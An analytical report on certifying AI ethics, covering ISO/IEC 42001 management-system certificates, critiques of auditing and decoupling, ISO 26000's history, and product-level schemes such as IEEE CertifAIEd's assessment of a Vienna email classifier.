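| System life cycle | 9 | Define tests and the criteria for using them |
| Data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality and meet them |
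| Information for interested parties | 4 | Give outsiders a way to report adverse impacts |
| Use of AI | 3 | Make sure people use the system as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among the parties |

The results go into a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the organisation has included and left out. The organisation can leave out a control if its own risk assessment shows no need for it and no law or contract requires it. It can also design its own controls. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

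The wording of the annexes is confusing. Every control in Annex A uses "shall", but an organisation has to implement only the controls it determines are necessary. Annex B repeats the controls, almost always with "should" instead, and adds pages of advice. The organisation must consider that advice but doesn't have to justify departing from it.

Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something, and none sets a minimum level of accuracy, safety or fairness.

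### What the organisation decides for itself

Many of the decisions that matter most to an outsider are the organisation's own.

| Subject | What the organisation has to do | What it can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (4.3) | Document the boundaries of the management system | Which products, activities and departments to cover |
| Interested parties (4.2) | Determine what they require | Which of those requirements to address |
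| Objectives (6.2) | Set, monitor and document them, and make them measurable "if practicable" | Whether fairness is one of them, and how much is enough |
| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | Distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks | Where the line lies |
| Controls (6.1.3) | Compare its controls with Annex A and justify the selection | Which controls to apply, and in what form |
| Measurement (9.1) | Decide what to measure and evaluate the results | The metrics and acceptable values |
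| Timing (8.2, 8.4, 9.2) | Repeat assessments and audits at planned intervals | How long the intervals are |

The scope of a certificate can be quite narrow. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained its certificate in November 2024, it listed four covered services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Limiting the scope this way is proper, and AWS is open about it, but customers should not assume that the certificate applies to other AWS services.

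The organisation's freedom has limits. Its policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, so it can't choose to ignore the law. It has to reassess risks when it proposes significant changes, and it can't leave individuals and society out of the assessment. Once it has named fairness as an objective, it has to plan how to achieve it and decide who will be responsible. But as Dhiman observes, the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts and law. If these don't provide a definition, the organisation supplies its own.

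### One fairness concern, from assessment to audit

Suppose a software company with sixty employees sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, so that recruiters only need to look at the top of the list. The company wants a certificate for the development and sale of this tool, and excludes the chatbot on its website from the scope. The company and the figures here are invented.

In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the word "fairness" appears in Annex B but not in clauses 4 to 10 or Annex A. Annex B lists it as an area to consider in an impact assessment and as an example of an objective an organisation might define. The company decides to make it an objective, partly because its customers keep bringing it up.

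During the impact assessment, a tester notices that the tool marks down applicants with career breaks. More women than men have taken time out to look after children, so the team suspects that the tool disadvantages women. The team runs the tool on 2,000 CVs from similarly qualified applicants, half of them women. The tool shortlists 200 men and 150 women, so women are shortlisted at 75% of the men's rate. The team records the result and the likely effect, which is that some women lose the chance of a job.

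The company then compares this with its risk criteria. It has set its own threshold, which is that the women's rate must be at least 80% of the men's. Annex B suggests basing acceptable values on, for example, expert recommendations and what interested parties expect compared with existing practice without AI. This is sensible, but it can make an old bias the benchmark. If recruiters reading every CV themselves used to shortlist women at 78% of the men's rate, an 80% threshold looks like progress.

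The tool fails at 75%, so the company has to treat the risk. It finds that the training data came from customers' past hiring decisions, which penalised career breaks. It corrects the data, retrains the model and repeats the test. The tool now shortlists 168 women and 200 men, a ratio of 84%. A manager accepts the remaining gap of 32 women per thousand.

If the company had chosen 70%, it could have sold the original tool unchanged. If it had chosen 90%, the retrained tool would still fail, and the company would have to improve it further, restrict its use or have a manager accept the risk. The company could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 with any of the three thresholds.

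The statement of applicability now includes the control on data quality (A.7.4) and the control on testing (A.6.2.4), which the company applies by repeating the fairness test before each release. It also includes monitoring after release (A.6.2.6) and a way for applicants to report unfair treatment (A.8.3). The company leaves out the three controls on using AI because its customers do the recruiting. An auditor might query this, since much of Annex B's advice on human reviewers who can override a system appears under those controls, but the company has documented its reason for leaving them out.

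Six months later, the company does an internal audit. It picks someone from finance who has trained as an auditor and had no part in building the tool. She asks for the fairness results of the last five releases and gets four. The March release wasn't tested because the only engineer who knew how to run the test was on holiday.

This is a nonconformity. The company runs the missing test, which gives 82%, and looks for other checks that depend on one person. It then changes its release software so that no version can go out without a fairness result, and top management discusses the failure at its next review. Without a management system, quite possibly nobody would have noticed the missing test. The best argument for the standard is that people forget things and a routine helps them find what they forgot.

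The internal auditor did not have to decide whether 80% was enough, and the external auditor won't have to either. The company also did not have to consult any applicants. Annex B mentions involving interested parties and suggests consulting experts, including users, "where necessary". Under IEEE 7000, a team would have needed representatives of the applicants from the start.

A company that sells such a tool in the EU must also meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment. Dhiman gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which these duties apply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption that the tool meets them, even though the text is now also a European standard, as the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), shows.

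### What a buyer learns from a certificate

The seller of an AI system knows much more about it than the buyer, and the economic case for certification starts from this information asymmetry. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two problems it causes. Buyers have trouble choosing a good supplier, and later have trouble checking whether it keeps its promises. A supplier can exploit both problems to charge more without offering anything better.

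Buyers can detect some qualities only with many observations or at great expense. Cihon and colleagues call these credence attributes and count bias among them. An employer with forty applicants for one job can hardly detect that its CV tool shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, but someone with data from hundreds of employers can. Cihon and colleagues use the term Potemkin attributes for qualities that buyers can't detect however much data they collect, because only insiders have the information. One example is whether the tool's maker tested its March release. ISO/IEC 42001 is largely about facts of this kind, which an auditor with access to the records can check for all the customers at once.

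Certification should also give careful companies credit for their work and other companies a reason to improve. Whether it does depends on what certification costs each company. Suppose a certificate brings a company €100,000 in extra business. A careful company already tests its models, so it spends only €40,000 on paperwork and auditors. A careless company would first have to set up proper testing, at a total cost of €150,000. Only the careful company applies, so buyers can tell the two apart. But if the careless company can pass the audit by writing some policies, at a total cost of €50,000, both apply and buyers can't tell from the certificate which company is careful.

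So the argument depends on whether the criteria reflect what buyers care about, the checks are honest, and bad performers find the certificate harder to get or keep. ISO/IEC 42001 can only partly meet these conditions.

Cihon and colleagues warn of one kind of decoupling, in which companies meet the criteria without achieving the intended result. This can happen when certifiers impose the same rule everywhere, fix one problem but cause another, or prevent companies from finding a better solution. ISO/IEC 42001 largely avoids such rigid rules by letting organisations set their own criteria, but this makes certificates hard to compare. Two vendors with fairness thresholds of 70% and 90% can hold the same certificate, and a buyer has to ask for the thresholds and test results to tell them apart. Organisations have to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate",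 and they decide who may see an impact assessment, so some of the information asymmetry remains after certification.

Another kind of decoupling occurs when a company holds a certificate but does not do what it promised on paper. Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by qualified, independent assessors who collect their own evidence rather than only reading the applicant's documents. ISO/IEC 42001 itself requires objective and impartial internal audits, but outside checks depend on the certification and accreditation bodies. Dhiman reports that certificates are typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year. If a model changes every week, buyers have to rely on the company's own monitoring for most of the time between visits.

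The standard has least influence over the burden of assessment and the consequences of failing it. Cihon and colleagues want assessments to be easy for companies that meet the criteria, and failure to do serious harm to a company's reputation or sales. SC 42 could help make assessments easier, and the standard does allow a small company to keep fewer documents than a large one. Buyers and regulators decide how much harm failure does, and a supplier that loses its certificate will suffer little if its customers never ask why.

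The costs may also fall on the wrong companies. Because ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO/IEC 27001, a company already certified for information security under the older standard can reuse its procedures, whatever the quality of its AI. A small company with an excellent model but no management system has to start from scratch. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of other certificates in which firms with higher revenues adopted the requirements more thoroughly because they had the resources. If the same is true of ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate may partly reflect a company's size.

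Cihon and colleagues wrote more than two years before ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. They found certification schemes for AI systems, individuals and organisations, but none for the management of processes, a gap the standard has since filled. They explain how such a certificate could help buyers, but the studies they cite as support are about environmental and quality management, which makes them at best indirect evidence about AI.

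### How many organisations have a certificate

The best source is the ISO Survey, a yearly count of valid certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 16 management system standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. The next edition included it for the first time, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement by the international association of accreditation bodies.

The survey found more than 3.28 million valid certificates on 31 December 2025, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001 (quality), 739,390 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and 599,532 for ISO 45001 (workplace safety). The headline figures don't list ISO/IEC 42001 separately, but only about 330,000 certificates remain for all other standards, so the AI standard had at most a tenth of the total. Its share was surely much smaller, because ISO/IEC 27001 alone had 96,709 certificates in the 2024 survey and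 the food safety standard ISO 22000 had 59,521.

The survey also misses some certificates. Global ACI counts only those from certification bodies with recognised accreditation. GlobalSTD credits the 2024 figures to the IAF CertSearch database. *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, from Germany's accreditation body DAkkS, explains that DAkkS does not require certification bodies to use it, so German certificates may be underrepresented.

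Certification bodies are still entering the market. Sartoretto reports that the Standards Council of Canada had accredited its first one for ISO/IEC 42001 by September 2025. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certification body accredited for the standard by the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies. BSI also reports rapidly growing demand, which is plausible, although it has an interest in saying so. Even an exact count of certificates would not show how much AI they cover, because a certificate for one CV-screening tool counts the same as one for every model in a large bank.

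## The case that ethics cannot be reduced to requirements

Supporters of IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 disagree about what an auditor should look at, but they agree that numbered clauses can serve some ethical purpose. Others doubt even that. Some think ethics depends on judgement, which nobody can write down in advance. Some think ethical rules work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks. And some, mostly sociologists and accounting scholars, think organisations adapt to audits in ways that help them pass and achieve little else.

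### One duty, written twice

People following ethical guidance have to weigh reasons in situations its writers may never have imagined, but a requirement has to lead different auditors to the same verdict. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why such agreement is hard to reach on words like "fairness" and "dignity". They are "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people interpret them through their own political and philosophical beliefs and can reasonably reach conflicting meanings. Two people can sincerely support dignity but want opposite things from the same system, and they may not notice until somebody has to apply the word.

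Suppose a care home installs an AI system that detects falls. Written as guidance, the duty to respect dignity might read: "The home should respect residents' dignity when using the system and consider how each resident feels about being watched."

A nurse who reads this guidance has to think about each resident. One wants a camera in her bathroom, because otherwise a carer will stand there while she washes. Her neighbour would find the same camera humiliating. A man with dementia can't say what he wants, and his children disagree. The guidance allows the home to treat these three people differently, but it also allows a careless home to put cameras in every bathroom and say it has considered the matter.

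An auditable clause for this duty might read, "The system shall not record images in bathrooms or toilets." Two auditors who visit on different days will almost certainly agree on whether the home conforms. The clause gives the man with dementia some protection even if nobody speaks up for him, but the teacher loses the arrangement she prefers. The home would also still conform if it switched to motion sensors and connected them to a loudspeaker that announced to the whole dining room that the resident of room 14 had been on the toilet for twenty minutes.

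The committee can add a clause about loudspeakers, but there will always be another case it hasn't covered. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) point out in *Institutionalized Organizations* that general rules often fit particular situations badly, as when a government prescribes a curriculum that doesn't suit the students in the room. A word like "dignity" is most useful in the unforeseen cases that a list of clauses leaves out.

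A committee could instead require the judgement itself: "The home shall record, for each resident, how it weighed the resident's wishes, privacy and safety." IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 both do something like this, but an auditor can check the record more easily than the reasoning in it. If the home pastes one thoughtful paragraph into forty files, an auditor can object only if willing to judge what the paragraph says.

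The best reply comes from medicine. Mittelstadt reports that high-level principles rarely appear explicitly in clinical decisions. Doctors mostly follow institutional policies that already take the principles into account, and they reason from precedents in similar cases. Most patients would probably prefer a nurse who follows a written rule on consent to one who works out what autonomy requires each time. A ban on bathroom cameras sets a minimum, and staff can still recognise that the loudspeaker is a bad idea.

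This works only if people don't mistake the minimum for the whole duty. Mittelstadt cites research in which professionals often followed the letter of codes rather than their spirit, or used them as checklists. He also argues that agreement on a principle doesn't justify any particular rule derived from it, so each step from principle to rule needs its own justification. Everybody in the care home may favour dignity, but someone still has to give the retired teacher a reason for the ban. In Europe, the same problem has led to a dispute over whether standards bodies should interpret fundamental rights at all.

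### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt's main argument is that ethical principles influence doctors only because medicine meets four institutional conditions that AI development doesn't. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers found that many had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). This convergence looked promising because medicine has decades of experience with such principles.

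Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and their fiduciary duties oblige them to put the patient's interests first. AI companies and their employees owe such duties mainly to shareholders. A developer also has no close equivalent of a patient, since the person who buys a system, the person who uses it and the person it affects may want different things.

Medicine also has norms that the profession developed over a long time and revised after disasters. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Respect for patients' autonomy came much later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on people, and the United States passed the National Research Act in 1974 after abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study. Software developers come from many disciplines and have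 no comparable shared history. They often never see the people their decisions harm.

One remaining condition is proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees that assess difficult cases. The other is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. The ACM and IEEE can expel a member, but in most countries that person can still write software.

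A standard could supply some of this:

| Condition | What a standard could supply | What it leaves missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims and fiduciary duties | A list of the people whom a system affects and what they expect | Any duty to put their interests first |
| Professional history and norms | A written account of good practice, which a committee can revise | The shared experience behind such norms |
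| Proven methods | A fixed sequence of steps and a record of decisions | Proof that the steps lead to better systems |
| Accountability | Named managers, regular audits and a certificate to lose | Compensation for victims, or a ban on practising |

The methods row is the most promising. Mittelstadt was sceptical of the methods available in 2019, such as value sensitive design. Researchers had tried them mostly in universities, and although the methods brought values and stakeholders into the process, they offered no good way to tell how far the finished product reflected those values. IEEE 7000 goes further because its teams can attach a testable threshold to each requirement, but the evidence for it is mostly student exercises. Mittelstadt also expects companies to drop ethical considerations that conflict with commercial incentives, which is roughly what happened at the telemedicine start-up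 in Vienna.

The problem in the first row is the hardest to fix. ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to accept risks to other people. A standards committee cannot add a clause that changes whose interests the company serves, though a legislature could do so, at least in part.

Still, medicine didn't start out with these institutions. People had to write the rules, and they built several of the institutions after scandals. Mittelstadt concedes that principles haven't fully succeeded in medicine either. He recommends, among other things, clear requirements for documenting models and datasets, independent ethical auditing, and licences for developers of high-risk AI. He wants AI ethics to address organisations and their business models as well as individual developers. ISO/IEC 42001 at least addresses the organisation, though it barely addresses whether the business model is defensible. So his paper,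 despite its title, supports enforceable standards more than it supports leaving ethics as guidance. He wrote it before the AI Act, which created legal duties for some systems but no general duty of loyalty to the people they affect.

### How organisations adapt to audits

*The Audit Society* (1999), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, is the best-known account of what auditing does to organisations. Power traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability, which organisations met by formalising their work so that auditors could check it. He argues that audits impose values of their own, often with harmful unintended consequences. In an AI company, an auditor can check a written risk assessment, but can't check a conversation over lunch in which one engineer talks another out of a bad idea. A team that wants to pass will write more assessments, and may spend less time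 on such conversations.

Meyer and Rowan had already explained why organisations might accept this willingly. They argue that organisations adopt many structures ceremonially, because society expects a proper organisation to have them. The structures bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. Where they get in the way, the organisation keeps them on paper and lets its staff work differently, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. A serious inspection would expose the gap, so organisations try to keep inspections rare and ceremonial, and outsiders often cooperate. Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud. Staff who believe in the official structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

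Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders have trouble judging the output. Customers and governments can inspect each car a factory makes, but nobody can easily discredit a high school graduate. Anyone with enough test images can check whether an AI model recognises stop signs, much as they could inspect a car, but there is no comparable test for whether it respects dignity. If they are right, the ethical parts of an AI certificate are the most likely to become ceremonial.

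Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, name the two kinds of decoupling that Cihon and colleagues warn about in certification. Policy–practice decoupling is a failure to carry out a policy. This would happen at an AI company if its policy required a fairness test before every release, but its engineers skipped the test when busy and filled in the form afterwards. The missed March test at the CV-screening company was a small, accidental case, and an internal audit caught it.

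In means–ends decoupling, an organisation carries out its policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. One example is an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, described in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026). It predicted each patient's future costs, although the purpose was to find the patients with the greatest medical need. The health system had spent less money on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. With a closer measure of need, the proportion of Black patients among those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who only checked that the cost predictions were accurate and the paperwork complete would have found nothing wrong.

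Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more common and more consequential form today, because organisations are under growing pressure to do what their policies say. When nobody can tell whether a policy works, Bromley and Powell expect organisations to build ever more complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals.

A standard that closes the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between means and ends. In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) argues that concrete, uniform rules with strong incentives make organisations comply, but work badly where causes are complicated and local conditions differ. His main example is Fairtrade's ban on child labour, which an auditor can check and which seems obviously right. But small farmers told researchers that enforcing the ban could reduce their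 families' income, and with it their children's chances of going to school.

Wijen's paper is theoretical, and its evidence on child labour comes from some farmers' statements. It has no data on how many children left school. Wijen also thinks standards writers can reduce the trade-off by encouraging adopters to make the goals their own and by writing versions for particular local conditions. ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each company set its own thresholds, may do less of the kind of harm linked to Fairtrade.

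In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) reports weaknesses that critics found in his thesis: it concentrates on the UK, lacks a mechanism to explain how the effects persist, and tends to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect. A researcher who studies only failed audits can learn how audits fail, but not how often. Studies of firms certified to older standards have measured some of these gaps directly, with mixed results.

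Decoupling also weakens the case for uncertified principles. A company that publishes ethical principles gets the legitimacy Meyer and Rowan describe without being inspected. An audit at least gives somebody a reason to compare the policy with the practice, though not every audit is worthwhile. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, consider auditing a promising way to manage AI risks, but warn that current approaches to writing audit standards can be "actively harmful".

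### ISO 26000 and the decision not to certify

ISO once declined to turn ethics into a certifiable standard. In 2005 it began work on ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, with representatives of industry, government, labour, consumers and non-governmental organisations, as well as research, consultancy and other services. According to *ISO*, a guide from the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), the standard was meant to encourage organisations to go beyond what the law requires. ISO published it on 1 November 2010 as guidance only.

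The scope of ISO 26000 calls any offer to certify an organisation against it a "misuse". ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, explained in a statement that ANSI (2010) published in the United States that the standard contains no requirements, so an auditor has nothing to audit against. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the drafters left requirements out.

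The explanation is partly the argument from judgement and partly politics. *Some thoughts on the characteristics of social responsibility and why*, an essay by a participant in the drafting, objects that a checklist inverts the "creative character" of social responsibility, and asks whether a management system can "manage" behaviour at all. Adam Greene, who co-chaired the industry group, recalls in *USCIB's Adam Greene says that ISO's member organisations are creating further confusion* that most groups opposed certification and only the one representing consultants wanted it. Consultants stood to earn money from certificates, but industry also had an interest in avoiding requirements that companies could fail to meet.

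Certifiers sold ISO 26000 certificates anyway. *Misconceptions and Misuse*, a log kept by a member of the industry group, records about twenty cases up to March 2013, some as minor as a website mentioning the "requirements" of ISO 26000. The Swiss certifier Swiss TS issued a certificate in July 2010, three months before ISO published the standard. It withdrew the certificate after ISO's Secretary-General wrote to the company, but a copy was still online in January 2012. Bureau Veritas, a large international certifier, included ISO 26000 in a certificate for Air France Industries in November 2010. In 2012, after complaints about that case, it reportedly gave a company in Málaga an "ISO 26000 evaluation certificate".

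The IAF had resolved against accredited certification, but its members had little power over the rest of the market. The Swiss accreditation body said that it couldn't forbid certifiers from auditing outside their accreditation. It urged them to call the result a "confirmation" instead of a certificate, a distinction that most customers would surely miss.

National standards bodies went further and turned the guidance in ISO 26000 into certifiable requirements, as Denmark did with DS 26001 and Austria with ONR 192500. Newspapers then reported that an Austrian gas company had been certified to ISO 26000, although the certifier had used ONR 192500. Greene complains that this reversed ISO's purpose, because an international standard was producing many different national ones. ISO couldn't stop it because it has no authority over the national bodies, which are its members.

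There is still a market for something that looks like a certificate. Speeki's *How social responsibility assurance builds stakeholder trust and strengthens your brand* acknowledges that ISO 26000 is not certifiable and offers companies a "conformance statement" instead. IWA 26, which appeared in 2017, is a more cautious compromise. RELX's *Guidance on Social Responsibility* describes it as a document that helps organisations use ISO 26000 within their existing management systems.

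The drafters kept ISO 26000 free of checklists, which left outsiders no way to test what companies said about it. The Dutch brewer Bavaria announced that it had "demonstrably implemented ISO 26000 in full". A customer could not have disproved this, because the standard contains no requirements, and a brewer could have made the same announcement whether it had rebuilt its whole supply chain or changed only its publicity.

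If IEEE and ISO had kept AI ethics as guidance, buyers would probably still have wanted proof, and somebody would have sold it to them, perhaps using criteria that fewer people had discussed.

### What ethics codes achieve on their own

Critics' claims about lost judgement assume that people exercise it when they have only principles to guide them. The best test of this in software is an experiment on the ACM's code of ethics, which Khan and colleagues cite in their review. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and were shown a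 short version of it.

All the students and professionals then decided what they would do in 11 situations, most of which came from real dilemmas that developers had posted online. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference for either group in any situation. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. Judging by the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

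The experiment has limits. It compared a code with a general reminder, because the control group was also told that ethics was important, according to the researchers' university (NC State, 2018). The decisions were hypothetical, and participants saw the code only once, without training or discussion. The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects. In the situation about collecting user data, 28% of the students who had seen the code chose the first of two options, compared with 44% of the other students. Among professionals, the figures were 31% and 39%. These differences could be due to chance or to a real effect of the code.

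Knowing about a real case may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the story changed anyone's mind. But the result fits Mittelstadt's view that AI ethics needs many more case studies from real companies.

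Research in other fields is less discouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt reports a meta-analysis that may explain the difference. It found that the existence of a code alone had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect when organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

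The best reply to the critics as a group is that a certifiable clause should be compared with what principles alone produced, which in software seems to have been very little. Principles alone rarely produced the ideal conduct they describe, so it makes little sense to compare the clause with that ideal. A ban on bathroom cameras covers a small part of dignity, but if care homes obey it, their residents gain something that a sentence about respect may never have given them. Enforcement needs a rule that someone can check, and standards provide such rules.

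Certifiable standards don't necessarily provide the enforcement. In the studies behind the meta-analysis, it came from managers and colleagues who were there every day, and an auditor who visits once a year is a much weaker presence. A certificate is meant to reassure people, which a company's list of AI principles rarely did, so it could leave them worse off than unenforced principles did if managers or customers take it as a reason to stop asking questions.

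## The case for certifying what systems do

A hospital that wants to buy an AI system mostly wants to know how the system behaves. IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 provide evidence about how a team or a company works, which is at best indirect evidence of the system's behavior. Some people would therefore accept only certificates based on tests of the system itself. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) makes a similar argument and calls for an AI equivalent of the airworthiness certificate that aviation authorities issue for an aircraft.

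### What a product certificate covers

Product certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Certifiers of AI management systems follow different rules, which build on ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025).

ISO/IEC 17065 leaves product tests to certification schemes. Each scheme sets the requirements for one type of product, the test methods and the checks after certification. Someone who took no part in evaluating the product decides whether to certify it. The manufacturer must report any change that could affect the result, and the certifier then decides whether to test again. The certifier must not sell consultancy to its clients.

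Suppose the company with the CV-ranking tool, which tested its releases against its own fairness threshold, could choose between the two kinds of certificate. The product scheme in this example is invented.

| | Management system certificate | Product certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The company's processes for developing and selling the tool | Version 4.2 of the tool, for CVs in English |
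| Test method | The company's choice | The same 2,000 CVs for every vendor |
| Pass mark | The company's own threshold | 80% for every vendor |
| A new version | The company follows its own release procedure | The certifier decides whether to retest |
| A release that nobody tested | A nonconformity for the company to correct | A version without a certificate |

An employer comparing two tools learns more from the product certificate, because both vendors had to pass the same test. But the certificate doesn't cover next month's version, or whether the vendor answers complaints. Product certification also requires somebody to set one pass mark for everyone, so the company no longer chooses its own. The pass mark need not be a percentage; IEEE 7001, for example, defines levels of transparency.

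Saparning wants each jurisdiction to set the pass mark for each use. Under his proposal, an assessor scores a deployment from 0 to 100 on risk (R), alignment with human goals (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). The system may run only if

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where τ stands for the thresholds. If every threshold is 60, a system with scores of 90, 85, 88, 55 and 92 may not run, although its average is 82. A developer therefore can't make up for poor human control with excellent logs. Where human safety is at stake, even the lower end of each score's margin of error has to clear the threshold.

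The proposal is rough in places. Saparning defines R as the probability and severity of harm, so under the formula as written, a more dangerous system would score better on risk. He presumably intends a higher score to mean less risk. A harder problem is that there is no agreed test for giving a system an alignment score of 85. In 2021, Cihon and colleagues considered documentation of data and models perhaps the most mature way to evaluate AI systems for certification, while methods for verifying fairness, explainability, safety and security were still under development. That may explain why some schemes that certify AI systems do surprisingly little testing.

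### An email sorter in Vienna

IEEE CertifAIEd, which IEEE has developed since 2018, certifies a particular product, service or system. It has four sets of criteria, for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* (2022) describes the accountability criteria and states that it is not an IEEE standard.

Assessors first rate how likely the system is to undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity and trust. They use these ratings to decide which sets of criteria apply and whether the system has a low, medium or high impact. A high-impact system has to satisfy all the accountability requirements, while a low-impact one has to satisfy only the smallest subset. Some requirements are mandatory and others are recommended. The evaluator scores the evidence from 1 to 5, and a 3 ("meets baseline requirements") is usually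 enough to pass, though riskier elements may need a higher score.

For human oversight, the evidence includes tools that explain the system's behaviour, a protocol for human intervention, a sign-off by management and an organisation chart. None of this requires the evaluator to test whether an operator using the system notices a wrong output in time. IEEE does recognise the danger of "rubber stamping", in which an organisation follows the letter of a requirement but not its spirit, and counts it as a factor against accountability.

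The first real-world trial took place at Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility group owned by the City of Vienna. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist there, describes it in *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*, an article for IEEE's standards association. The group's energy company receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day. Sorting them into about 15 categories took one person the whole working day, so the group trained a classifier on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. An employee still reads every email and decides how to handle it.

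A panel of five IEEE experts heard an explanation of the system, rated it low-risk and chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria. Wiener Stadtwerke then had to provide evidence on 43 criteria, from error analysis to the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference". It compiled a 150-page document called a Case for Ethics. Slides from Digital Austria (2022) give examples of the evidence: system architecture, strategy papers, screenshots, organisation charts, minutes of meetings and results of data analysis. The experts commented on each criterion and confirmed that the system deserved certification.

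The data analysis comes closest to a test, but the applicant supplied it. Schabus doesn't mention the experts running any emails through the classifier, and he gives no error rate. By his figures, one employee could have sorted a thousand test emails in a day, and the experts could have compared her categories with the classifier's. They could also have checked whether emails in poor German went to the wrong team more often. A light check is reasonable for a low-risk system, and the panel's written feedback probably helped. But the panel reviewed documents about a system, much as a management system auditor does.

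IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) presented Vienna as the first city in the world to earn the mark, but the assessment had covered only one classifier, the email sorter, in a group with more than 15,000 employees.

The process today is similar. According to IEEE SA's *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd™ Assessment Process*, an authorised assessor guides the applicant and a separate certifier reviews the Case for Ethics. The assessor and applicant also discuss the budget in their first meeting, according to IEEE SA's *AI Ethics Certification*, and the assessor later comments on the evidence before the certifier sees it. The applicant pays, and IEEE sets the price according to the size and scope of the job.

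Products that have had only a basic review by a licensed individual assessor can also carry a cheaper "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* puts the company's listing fee at $499 a year. Upgrading to full certification costs a one-time $2,999, minus the listing fee. That would pay for a few days of an expert's time, which is not much for reviewing 150 pages, let alone testing the product.

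IEEE acknowledges that a certificate loses its value over its period of validity unless someone updates it as technology, law and expectations change.

### Reading emotions from faces

The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is a detailed questionnaire about a single system. Its six dimensions are fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor assesses the system's risk in each dimension, gathers evidence and uses it to argue that the system meets the criteria. Like CertifAIEd, the catalogue relies mainly on documentation, but assessors can add their own tests.

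Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald did this in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), using software from RIOT, an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's facial expression. The software classifies expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise. Nobody maintained the original any more, so the researchers rebuilt it and tested the copy.

The copy was right 53.88% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four emotions. The accuracy figures in the documentation had looked acceptable. The new tests also measured confidence, the probability the software gives to its chosen answer, which was only about 27%. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four categories of ln 4, or about 1.39. So the software gave all four emotions nearly the same probability, even when it picked the right one. The researchers also found that the training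 images carried no information about age, gender or race, so they could not assess fairness.

They built a larger model, added images, labelled the faces by demographic group and tested again.

| Measure | Result for the new model |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.19% (minimum: 60%) |
| Female and male faces | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
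| People under 70 | More than 68% |
| People aged 70 and over | 45.61% |
| Blurred images | 54.89% |
| Confidence | 78.7% |

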